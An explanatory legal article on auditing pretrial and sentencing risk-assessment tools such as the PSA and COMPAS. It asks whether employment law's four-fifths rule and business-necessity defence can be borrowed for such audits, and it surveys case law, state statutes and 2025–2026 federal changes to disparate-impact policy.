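# Auditing court risk-assessment tools with the four-fifths rule and the business-necessity defence

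## Court risk tools and the origins of disparate-impact law

A risk tool estimates a defendant's chance of rearrest or of missing a court date. Some tools are checklists that a clerk can total by hand, and others are statistical models that run in software. Judges and corrections officers in the United States use them before trial, at sentencing and in parole decisions. At each stage, as Chouldechova noted in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a high-risk classification can directly worsen what happens to the defendant. A risk tool resembles a hiring test in that both turn facts about a person into a score, and someone with power over that person acts on it.

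Employment lawyers have argued since the 1970s over what should follow when a hiring test fails one racial group more often than another. That argument produced the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for when a gap between groups is large enough to need justifying, and the business-necessity defence, which employers use to justify it. Both grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a Supreme Court case about employment at a North Carolina power plant, unrelated to criminal courts.

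### From a defendant's record to a risk category

Soon after an arrest, a judge holds a bail hearing to decide whether the defendant goes home until trial, and on what conditions. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures created in 2013, is used only for this pretrial decision. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, the researchers began with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions but could analyse only about half, because in the rest the defendant had stayed in jail or the data had gaps. A defendant in jail cannot miss a hearing, so the PSA is based on the records of people whom judges had released.

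The tool combines nine factors, mostly from the criminal record, to estimate three outcomes before the case ends: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. It does not use race, ethnicity or geography, as the Arnold Foundation stated in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). It does not use juvenile records either, and Utah's courts tell staff to work from the adult history in *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018).

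In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting while another charge is pending. The defendant has one misdemeanour conviction and missed one hearing last year. The point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give the following result. A dash marks a factor that the score does not use.

| Factor | Answer | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
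|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearing, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearing, older | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
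| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Reported result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No violence flag** |

Changing a single fact can substantially change the scores. If the same defendant were 23, they would lose the two age points and drop from 5 to 4 on the new-arrest scale. If the charge were a violent offence instead of shoplifting, the violence total would double to 4 and the judge would see a violence flag. The outcome predicted by the new-arrest score includes arrests by citation or summons and does not require a conviction.

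Before a court system adopts the PSA, it must write a local policy called a release conditions matrix, which pairs each combination of scores with conditions of release, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*. In the organization's leaflet for Fresno County, California, a score of 1 for failure to appear and 2 for new arrest leads to release on recognizance, meaning that the defendant goes home on a promise to return. The judge may depart from the matrix and always makes the final decision. In Pierce County, Washington, courts released 64 per cent of the people in one booked sample, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research found that people with lower scores were more likely to be released. That does not prove that judges follow the tool, since a judge without the scores would see the same long record and might detain the same people.

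COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, covers more of the criminal process. Northpointe, now called equivant, first developed it in 1998 and sells modules for pretrial services, jails, probation, prisons and parole. COMPAS has a pretrial scale for missed hearings and new felony arrests, but its most widely used scales estimate general and violent recidivism, and those are the scores a judge may see at sentencing.

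COMPAS uses much more than the criminal record. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), published by Northpointe, describes a general scale based on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. The violent scale is the sum of five items, each multiplied by a fixed weight: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and problems with work or education. Age has a large effect on the score. In Northpointe's example, a 51-year-old man with several arrests for violence and a first arrest at 33 scores in the third of ten risk bands. If he were 25, with a first arrest at 16, he would score in the eighth. The violent score excludes the current charge because Northpointe's research found it a poor predictor of later violence in general.

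The ten bands are deciles that place a defendant relative to a norm group, a reference sample of people in the criminal justice system. Northpointe ranked the group's scores and divided them into ten parts of roughly equal size. A defendant in decile 8 has a higher raw score than about 70 per cent of the norm group, but this does not mean an 80 per cent chance of rearrest. On the recidivism scales, deciles 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In one composite norm group of 7,381 people, a raw general-recidivism score of 0.2 was medium risk and any higher score was high risk.

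At sentencing, judges usually see the score in a presentence report, which a probation agent writes after a conviction. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017) makes a COMPAS assessment part of preparing every such report. Agents are supposed to use the results to plan supervision and treatment, not to recommend prison over probation. Two judges in a Kalamazoo County pilot, which covered almost 350 reports, wrote that the added information had not changed their sentences but had helped them choose probation terms. The only evidence for this is the judges' own account, because nobody compared their sentences with those of judges who lacked the information. Some states go further than Michigan. Chouldechova reported that statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia permit the use of risk tools in setting the sentence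 itself, provided that it stays within the guidelines.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the Duke Power Company added a testing requirement at its Dan River Steam Station in Draper, North Carolina.

Until then, Duke Power had discriminated openly. Black employees could work only in Labor, one of the plant's five departments, where the highest-paying job paid less than the lowest-paying job in the other four. When the lawsuit began, 14 of the plant's 95 employees were Black, and 13 of them sued. These facts come from the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971).

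Duke Power introduced its two requirements, a high school diploma and aptitude tests, in stages. In 1955 it began requiring a diploma for a first assignment to any department except Labor, and for transfers from Coal Handling to the better "inside" departments. When it stopped confining Black workers to Labor in 1965, it extended the diploma rule to transfers out of Labor. From 2 July 1965, new employees needed both a diploma and satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests to work outside Labor. That September the company let existing employees without a diploma qualify for an inside job by passing two tests, the Wonderlic, which purports to measure general intelligence, and the Bennett, which covers mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

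Black workers were much less likely to meet either requirement. The 1960 census showed that 34 per cent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12 per cent of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58 per cent of white test-takers and 6 per cent of Black test-takers passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett. Neither pair of figures describes Duke Power's workforce. The plant had only 14 Black employees, so local pass rates would have been unreliable anyway. The Court of Appeals had already agreed that white workers did far better under the requirements. The Supreme Court attributed the gap to the inferior education that Black children had received in North Carolina's segregated schools.

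The Court of Appeals had nonetheless held that the diploma and test rules were lawful, because it found no racial purpose behind them and the company had applied them alike to white and Black workers. Duke Power also paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school, which was some evidence of good will.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII forbids "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that good intent does not excuse tests that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and "are unrelated to measuring job capability". Under what he called the "touchstone" of business necessity, an employer could keep a test that excluded Black applicants only by showing that it was related to job performance.

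Duke Power could not meet that standard. It had adopted both requirements without any meaningful study of whether they predicted good work; a vice president testified only that the company thought they would improve the overall quality of the workforce. But white employees hired before the diploma rule who had never finished school continued to perform well and win promotions. Between July 1965 and November 1966, non-graduates made up nearly the same share of promoted white employees as of the whole white workforce.

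Burger also set limits that later courts have relied on. Title VII does not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications, and it forbids preference for any group, minority or majority. Employers may still use tests, provided they "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". The Court gave great deference to the EEOC's guidelines on how a company should prove that its tests do this. In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies replaced earlier versions of those guidelines with the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule.

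### The burden of proof, from Wards Cove to the 1991 Act

In *Griggs*, the Court put the burden of justifying a test on the employer. Eighteen years later, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a narrower majority moved that burden away from the employer. Filipino and Alaska Native workers at salmon canneries in Alaska had complained that they filled the unskilled jobs on the canning line while white workers held most of the better-paid jobs elsewhere at the sites. The lower court had treated that contrast as enough to require the companies to justify their hiring methods.

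The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Byron White wrote that courts could learn little from comparing one part of a workforce with another, because the companies did not hire their accountants, engineers and boat captains from among the line workers. Courts should instead compare the people in those jobs with qualified people in the relevant labour market. White also required the plaintiffs to tie the disparity to specific practices, such as nepotism or separate hiring channels, instead of pointing to the resulting racial balance.

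The majority then rewrote the justification stage. An employer now had only a burden of production, meaning it had to offer some evidence of a business reason. The workers kept the burden of persuasion throughout, so they lost if the evidence was evenly balanced. The practice had to serve the employer's legitimate goals in a significant way, but it did not have to be "essential" or "indispensable". In dissent, Justice Harry Blackmun accused the majority of taking "three major strides backwards in the battle against race discrimination".

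Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII for the first time. The Act returned the burden of persuasion on business necessity to the employer and kept the requirement that plaintiffs identify the specific employment practice they are challenging. A disparate-impact claim under 42 U.S.C. § 2000e–2 now has three steps.

1. The plaintiff shows that the employer uses a particular practice that causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Where the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the plaintiff may challenge the process as a whole.
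2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". An employer that proves that the practice did not cause the disparity has no need to justify it.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice was available and that the employer refused to adopt it. On what counts as an alternative, Congress restored the law of 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*.

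That text is still in force, but the federal government now reads it differently. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that a disparity alone cannot make an employer liable. In the Office's view, the three steps serve to expose probable intentional discrimination, and an employer satisfies the second by showing that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Courts are free to disagree, and the opinion is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where nobody proved discriminatory intent.

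### Disparate impact and disparate treatment

The 1991 text covers disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that was not designed to discriminate harms one group more than others. Title VII's older and more familiar prohibition is on disparate treatment, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) as intentional discrimination because of race or another protected trait.

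A county would be engaging in disparate treatment if it added a point to every Black defendant's risk score. Disparate impact can occur even if the county leaves race out of the score. Suppose it gives three points for a pending charge, as the PSA does. If Black defendants there more often have a pending charge, perhaps because police patrol their neighbourhoods more heavily, they will score higher on average even though nobody who built or used the tool considered race.

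A higher score harms a defendant only through what the court does with it. Chouldechova analysed a simple sentencing policy in which defendants rated high-risk receive the maximum term under the guidelines and all others receive the minimum. The gap in average sentence between two groups then equals the difference between the two terms multiplied by the difference in the share of each group rated high-risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the range is 12 to 24 months and that 40 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other are rated high-risk. The first group's average sentence is then 12 × 0.20 = 2.4 months longer. If a high score instead led to a place in a treatment programme, the same disparity in ratings might count as a benefit to the first group.

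Some tools raise questions of both disparate treatment and disparate impact. COMPAS by default ranks women against women and men against men, so a woman and a man with the same raw score can land in different deciles. This is an explicit use of sex, and the defendant in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about COMPAS at sentencing, objected to it. The explicit use of sex matters for an audit because business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination under Title VII. In *Ricci*, New Haven feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. The US Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment.

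The three steps of this framework would need adapting for a tool that scores criminal defendants instead of job applicants. The "particular practice" might be the whole tool, the three points for a pending charge, the cut-off between medium and high risk, or the matrix that turns scores into conditions of release. Defendants are not applying for a job, so there is no job performance for the score to predict. A company or foundation builds the tool, a county adopts it and a judge makes the decision, so it is unclear whose refusal of a better alternative would count.

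## Which law governs a court's risk tool

Title VII does not cover how a court treats defendants. The statute bars employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes from discriminating in employment, according to a 2026 summary by the Office of Legal Counsel. If a county court gave an aptitude test to people applying to be clerks or probation officers, the three steps of a disparate-impact claim would apply to that test. Title VII does not apply when the county scores a defendant at a bail hearing, because the defendant is not applying for a job.

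Federal law has no general ban on disparate impact. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact liability one statute at a time, for employment in 1971, age discrimination at work in 2005 and housing in 2015. No comparable federal statute protects people charged with crimes. An auditor who finds that a tool fails the four-fifths rule therefore needs another legal basis for calling it unlawful. That basis could be the Constitution, the conditions attached to federal funding, or state statutes, a few of which specifically address risk tools.

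### Equal protection and the need to prove purpose

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws, and it binds judges, prosecutors and counties. Any defendant may invoke it in the criminal case or in a civil-rights suit against the responsible officials, but a violation is difficult to prove.

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police department of Washington, D.C., challenged a written test of verbal ability called Test 21. Between 1968 and 1971, 57 per cent of Black applicants failed it, compared with 13 per cent of white applicants. The pass rates of 43 and 87 per cent give an impact ratio of about 0.49, far below four-fifths. The court of appeals applied the *Griggs* standard to the applicants' constitutional claim and ruled for them.

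The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Byron White, who later wrote *Wards Cove*, held that a neutral law serving a legitimate end does not violate equal protection merely because it burdens one race more than another. The challenger must show that the law stems from a discriminatory purpose. White worried that any other rule would endanger many tax, welfare and licensing laws that burden poor people more than rich people. *Davis* is the closest precedent for the audit considered here because the applicants asked the Court to apply the legal test from employment law to a constitutional claim, and it refused.

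A disparity is still evidence of discriminatory purpose. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a case about a suburb that refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing, the Court listed facts from which a judge may infer purpose, including the size of the impact, the history behind the decision, the sequence of events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure and what officials said at the time. Impact alone is enough only in rare cases, where a pattern is so stark that only race could explain it.

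Knowledge of a disparity also does not prove intent. Massachusetts gave military veterans an absolute preference for civil-service jobs when more than 98 per cent of its veterans were men. The Court upheld the preference in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) because a challenger had to show that the legislature acted at least partly "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. A county that adopts a risk tool after reading a report on the tool's racial disparities is in much the same position. If officials wanted fewer missed hearings and accepted the disparity as a consequence, a challenge would fail under *Feeney*.

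### *McCleskey v. Kemp*

The Supreme Court considered statistics about criminal punishment in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). A Georgia jury had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer during a furniture store robbery. McCleskey relied on a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s.

In the study's raw figures, defendants charged with killing a white person received a death sentence in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for those charged with killing a Black person. The rate also varied with the combination of the defendant's race and the victim's.

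| Defendant | Victim | Cases ending in a death sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 22% |
| White | White | 8% |
| White | Black | 3% |
| Black | Black | 1% |

Killings of white victims might more often have involved robbery or other aggravating facts, which would make the raw rates misleading. Baldus and colleagues therefore recorded some 230 other features of the cases and fitted statistical models to separate their influence from that of race. In one model that controlled for 39 non-racial variables, defendants whose victims were white had 4.3 times the odds of a death sentence. The odds ratio for the defendant's own race was only 1.1.

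The trial judge thought the study was unreliable because of gaps in the data and weaknesses in the models. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically valid but still ruled against McCleskey, by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that McCleskey had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with discriminatory purpose, and that he had offered no evidence specific to that case. The study also did not prove that Georgia's legislature had kept the death penalty because of its racial effects.

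Powell distinguished McCleskey's case from employment and jury-selection cases, where courts accept statistics as proof of intent. In those cases, he wrote, the figures concern fewer decision-makers and fewer relevant variables, and the person accused of bias has a chance to explain the numbers. Each capital jury, by contrast, is newly formed and weighs a unique mix of facts about a crime and a defendant, and courts do not usually require jurors to explain their verdicts. Because discretion is essential to criminal justice, Powell demanded "exceptionally clear proof" before inferring that someone had abused it. He also feared that McCleskey's argument would extend to every kind of sentence and every group, which Justice William Brennan, in dissent, said sounded like "a fear of too much justice". Powell suggested that legislatures were better placed to weigh such studies.

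Some of Powell's reasons apply poorly to a risk tool. The tool applies one formula to every defendant, so an auditor can rerun it on thousands of records and know exactly which inputs produced each score. The county that chose it and the company that built it can be asked to explain their choices. In these respects a risk tool is more like the hiring tests in employment cases than the juries in Georgia. But these differences mainly help a defendant prove causation. A defendant could prove that the three points for a pending charge widen a racial gap and still lose, for lack of evidence that anyone included the points in order to widen it. The defendant would also have to connect the disparity in scores to the judge's decision in an individual case.

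The best-known challenge to a risk tool, *State v. Loomis* (2016), did not include an equal-protection claim. Eric Loomis argued instead that a sentence informed by COMPAS denied him due process, meaning a fair procedure based on accurate and individual information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence and allowed judges to consider the score as long as it did not determine the sentence. It also required presentence reports to warn judges, among other things, that studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

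### Title VI and federal money

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal financial assistance. It does not cover sex, so COMPAS's separate norms for women and men fall outside it. State court systems, probation departments and sheriffs commonly receive federal grants, and for half a century Title VI was the closest federal equivalent to the employment test.

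The equivalent came from a regulation, not the statute. Title VI instructs federal agencies to issue rules to carry out its ban, and the Justice Department adopted one in 1966, based on a model that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had written in 1964. It prohibited "criteria or methods of administration which have the effect of subjecting individuals to discrimination". A points table used to decide who is released before trial easily fits that wording. A challenger would not have needed to prove why the county chose the table.

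In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that private individuals could not sue to enforce the regulation. Alabama gave its driving-licence exam only in English, and Sandoval sued on behalf of residents who could not read it, arguing that the policy had the effect of discriminating by national origin. Earlier cases had let private individuals sue over violations of Title VI itself, but the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, while the regulation forbade conduct that the statute permits. The Court left the regulation in place, assuming for the purposes of the case that it was valid, but remarked that it was in "considerable tension" with earlier decisions.

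From then on, a defendant harmed by a risk tool's disparate impact could complain to the Justice Department, which could investigate the county, negotiate changes and ultimately threaten its funding. The defendant could not ask a federal judge to enforce the rule, so enforcement depended on the priorities of whoever ran the department.

Those priorities reversed on 23 April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order withdrew earlier presidents' approvals of the effects rules and directed the Attorney General to begin repealing or amending those rules across all agencies. The Department of Justice (2025) then repealed its own general effects rule, along with related provisions on the siting of facilities, affirmative action and employment. The repeal took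 effect on publication, on 10 December 2025, and the department announced that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact liability against recipients of its funding.

The Department of Justice gave two main legal reasons. First, it argued that an agency Congress has told to carry out a ban on intentional discrimination cannot also prohibit unintentional effects. It relied on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency. Second, it argued that a recipient that fears liability for outcomes will track race and adjust its decisions to even out the results, which the Constitution may forbid.

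The statutory argument is the stronger of the two, because *Sandoval* had already described the rule as forbidding what Title VI allows. But *Sandoval* did not strike the rule down, and it had stood for almost sixty years. The concern about racial adjustment depends on how the recipient uses its figures. A county that measures a disparity and then drops a question with no predictive value has not assigned anyone a score by race. A later administration could try to restore the rule, but after *Loper Bright* it would have to persuade judges that the statute supports the rule.

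Private individuals can still sue under Title VI's ban on intentional discrimination. But for a court that receives federal money, the ban adds little to the Fourteenth Amendment, because the Supreme Court reads both to prohibit the same racial classifications.

### State laws that look at effects

Some states have their own rules against discriminatory effects. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, passed two years after *Sandoval*, forbids state, county and local government to use criteria or methods of administration that have the effect of discriminating by race, colour, national origin or gender. Its wording closely follows the federal regulation, but it gives injured people the right to sue, which they lacked under *Sandoval*. California's Government Code section 11135 applies to programmes that the state runs or funds. Its implementing regulations cover discriminatory effects, and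 a companion section lets private parties sue for court orders but not for damages.

These laws are the closest to the employment framework of any that a defendant can use, because they cover the effects of a government practice and do not require proof of discriminatory purpose. But their application to a risk tool is uncertain. A county pretrial office that scores defendants looks like a government programme using a method of administration. A judge's detention order, however, is a judicial act, and other courts may be unwilling to review thousands of such orders through a civil-rights suit. A claim against the office that selected and configured the tool would therefore be stronger than a claim against the judges who read its scores.

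Justice Powell suggested in *McCleskey* that legislatures, not judges, should decide what to do about racial statistics, and some state legislatures later acted on this. Kentucky in 1998 and North Carolina in 2009 let defendants use statistics to contest a death sentence, though North Carolina repealed its law in 2013. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 went much further. The legislature wrote it expressly to depart from *McCleskey*, and it covers the criminal process well beyond capital cases.

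Under Penal Code section 745, which contains the Act's main provisions, a defendant does not have to prove intent. One way to establish a violation is to show that the defendant received a longer or more severe sentence than similarly situated people convicted of the same offence, and that courts in the same county imposed such sentences more often on people of the defendant's race. The defendant must prove the violation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. A parallel provision covers more serious charges and convictions.

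When a defendant relies on statistics, the Act requires the evidence as a whole to show a "significant difference" between comparable people, and the prosecution can then give race-neutral reasons for it. The judge may consider statistical significance, the usual test of whether a gap could easily be due to chance, but the Act does not require it. This matters in a small county, where a real pattern might involve only a few dozen cases. Under amendments from 2022, a reason is not race-neutral if implicit, systemic or institutional bias has influenced it. If the defendant succeeds, the judge can reduce a charge, dismiss an enhancement or vacate the sentence.

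In such a case, the prosecution can cite risk scores as part of its explanation. Suppose that Black defendants in a county receive longer terms for burglary than comparable white defendants, and the prosecution replies that the Black defendants had higher risk scores. An audit might show that most of the gap in scores comes from arrests for minor drug offences in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods. The defence could then argue that institutional bias influenced the scores, so they are not a race-neutral reason. This argument follows from the text of the Act, but the leading early decision on access to data, *Young v. Superior Court* (2022), arose from a traffic stop, not a risk tool. It held that a defendant seeking the county's records need only offer a plausible factual basis for thinking that a violation might have occurred.

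A whole tool's impact ratio alone would not prove a violation. Section 745 compares people who engaged in similar conduct and are similarly situated, while a simple ratio compares everyone in one group with everyone in another. The listed violations also concern charges, convictions and sentences, and do not mention pretrial release. A defendant jailed because of a high PSA score would therefore have trouble bringing a complaint under the Act, even though detention often influences the rest of the case.

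### Duties attached to the tool itself

Several states regulate pretrial tools directly. The following table gives the duties as the legislatures first enacted them.

| Statute | Enacted | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| California Penal Code § 1320.35 | 2019 | Pretrial agencies must validate their tool at least every three years. They must test its accuracy and measure any disparate effect or bias by gender, race or ethnicity. |
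| New York Criminal Procedure Law § 510.45 | 2019 | Tools must be designed and used so that their results are free from discrimination by race, sex or another protected trait. Agencies must revalidate them regularly and release the studies and anonymised data on request. |
| Idaho Code § 19-1910 | 2019 | The records used to build and validate a tool must be open to inspection and testing. Defendants may see how their own score came about, and no builder may invoke trade secrecy to prevent it. |
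| Illinois Code of Criminal Procedure, 725 ILCS 5/110-5 | 2021 | A court may use a regularly validated tool but may not deny release on that basis alone. Defence counsel must receive the scoring system, and the defendant may challenge the tool's validity. |

California's statute comes closest to requiring an audit. It defines validating a tool as measuring both how well the tool predicts missed hearings and new offences and whether its effects differ between groups, so testing predictive accuracy alone is not enough. Agencies had to validate their tools by 1 July 2021 and must do so again at least every three years, so an agency that validated its tool on that date and never again has been in breach since July 2024. Agencies must also publish the factors in the tool, their weights and the validation studies.

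But the California legislature set no limit on how large a disparity may be and chose no formula for measuring it. One agency could report the share of each group rated low-risk, while another reported how often the tool wrongly predicts rearrest. A county could publish an impact ratio of 0.6 and still comply fully. The four-fifths rule could serve as a common benchmark for reporting, as long as nobody presents it as a legal limit.

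New York's duty is more demanding as written, because it covers a tool's results and not only the study of them. But it leaves open what makes a result discriminatory. If "discriminatory" means what it does in *Davis*, a tool without race among its inputs will almost always pass. If it includes disparate impact, many tools in use could fail. An auditor should report the figures under both readings and leave the choice to a court.

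Idaho's bill originally required proof that a tool was free of bias before courts could use it, but legislators dropped that requirement and kept the transparency rules. The final law sets no standard of fairness, but it removes one of the main obstacles to testing for it. In *Loomis*, the defendant could not examine the weights in COMPAS because the developer treated them as a trade secret. Illinois lets the defendant contest the tool's validity in the same hearing in which the judge relies on it. A study showing that the tool predicts poorly for one group would be directly relevant to that challenge.

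The First Step Act of 2018 imposes a similar duty on the Attorney General, though not on courts. Every year, the Attorney General must review the tool that scores people in federal prisons and look for unwarranted disparities in reoffending rates among "similarly classified" prisoners from different demographic groups. This is a test of calibration, which means that people with the same score have the same recorded outcome rate in every group. The four-fifths rule instead compares how often each group gets the favourable score, so a tool can pass one test and fail the other. An auditor therefore has to establish which disparity a statute refers to before calculating anything.

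### The Uniform Guidelines in late 2026

The Uniform Guidelines have never governed how courts treat defendants, because they cover employee selection. An auditor who borrows their four-fifths rule is relying on a well-known convention that has been used for almost fifty years. The rule's standing in employment is therefore relevant, and in 2026 the federal government began dismantling it.

In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines violated both Title VII and the Constitution. It objected chiefly that they treat a practice with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it in the prescribed way, which it said pushes employers towards race-based decisions. The Office relied heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that the Voting Rights Act's ban on discriminatory results creates liability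 only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

Lawyers have given conflicting accounts of whom the opinion binds. The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) called it binding on all federal agencies. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a law firm's note to employers, said it bound only the EEOC, which had requested it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reported that it was not legally binding and could not protect employers from private suits or state enforcement.

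These accounts are easier to reconcile if the executive branch is considered separately. In *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions*, the Office describes its work as giving "controlling advice" to executive branch officials. An executive order of February 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) goes further and makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General controlling on all federal employees in their official duties. The wider reading is therefore more convincing than the claim that only the EEOC must follow the opinion. The opinion does not bind anyone outside the executive branch. The Office acknowledged in *Best Practices for OLC Opinions* (2005) that it has no authority to advise the judiciary or private parties. A state judge, a county or an auditor may find the opinion's reasoning persuasive but need not follow it.

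Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that a group of former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, called the opinion "legally flawed" on 1 July. They warned that it could mislead employers, who can still be sued under the statute.

The federal government soon applied the opinion to its own hiring. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the Guidelines from its personnel regulations but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related and professionally developed. The change took effect on 31 July 2026, according to the employment law firm NT Lakis, and left the EEOC's own version of the Guidelines valid. OPM issued it as an interim rule, which takes effect immediately, but the agency can still revise or withdraw it after 60 days of public comment.

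The EEOC's version matters more because private employers consult it. By the time of the opinion, the agency had already stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, according to the National Law Review. It had published plans to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines and take effect in January 2027. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that such dates are often missed and that an agenda entry does not change the law. A separate proposal to end the duty to keep records of selection outcomes by race and sex had to go through public comment first.

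In October the draft rescission was under White House review, the last stage before publication, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* described the agency as close to withdrawing the Guidelines. By early December 2026 there was no public report that the EEOC had issued the final rule. The Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, therefore appeared to remain in place, although the agency no longer believed they were lawful.

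Even a completed rescission would leave Title VII's text unchanged. Employees could still bring disparate-impact claims, and employers would still have to defend their practices. As the National Law Review explained, rescission would remove the official method for proving that a test is job-related, and it is an open question whether courts would still find that method persuasive. The four-fifths calculation would stay the same either way, but an auditor who cites the rule in 2027 may be citing a withdrawn guideline and should give its version and date.

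### What an auditor may claim

Suppose an auditor finds that a county's pretrial tool rates 60 per cent of white defendants and 42 per cent of Black defendants as low-risk, an impact ratio of 0.7. The auditor can report that the tool falls below the four-fifths threshold that federal guidelines have used for hiring tests, but this doesn't establish that the tool is illegal, that the county has discriminated or that any defendant is entitled to a new hearing. The finding is useful because it shows the county where to look. A county could give the threshold legal force by writing it into its contract with the vendor, and a ratio of 0.7 might then put the vendor in breach.

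An auditor who claims that the county has broken the law must identify a specific duty and show a failure to meet it. In California, the auditor might show that the last validation is four years old or that it never measured differences by ethnicity. In New York, the auditor might show that an agency refused to release the data behind its study. These failures are often easier to prove than discrimination because the evidence is a date or a missing document. They can occur without any disparity, and a tool with a troubling ratio may still comply with every duty. In a state with a general effects law, such as Illinois, the ratio can support the first step of a claim, but a court would still have to decide whether the law covers the tool and whether the county can justify using it.

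The figures can also become evidence of intent. Even the Office of Legal Counsel, in an opinion hostile to disparate-impact liability, accepted that statistics may support an inference of intentional discrimination when other facts point the same way. For a risk tool, those facts would be in the county's files, so an auditor should preserve the minutes of the meeting at which officials chose the cut-off, any earlier drafts of the points table and any warnings from staff. Significant facts would include officials moving the cut-off after learning which defendants the change would keep in jail, skipping their usual review or giving a reason that their own data contradicted. Together with records of such facts, a ratio of 0.7 could help a defendant meet the standard in *Arlington Heights*. Without those records, the constitutional claim would probably fail under *Davis* and *McCleskey*.

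## Computing the impact ratio for a risk tool

The four-fifths rule appears in the Uniform Guidelines (29 C.F.R. § 1607.4(D)), which the EEOC (1978) and three other agencies adopted. A selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate "will generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence" of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact, while a rate above four-fifths generally will not. The rule applies to race, sex and ethnic groups.

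The same paragraph allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting programme has made the minority or female candidates atypical of the usual applicants. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at results from the same test in similar places. They may also infer adverse impact if an employer kept no records and employs noticeably few members of a group.

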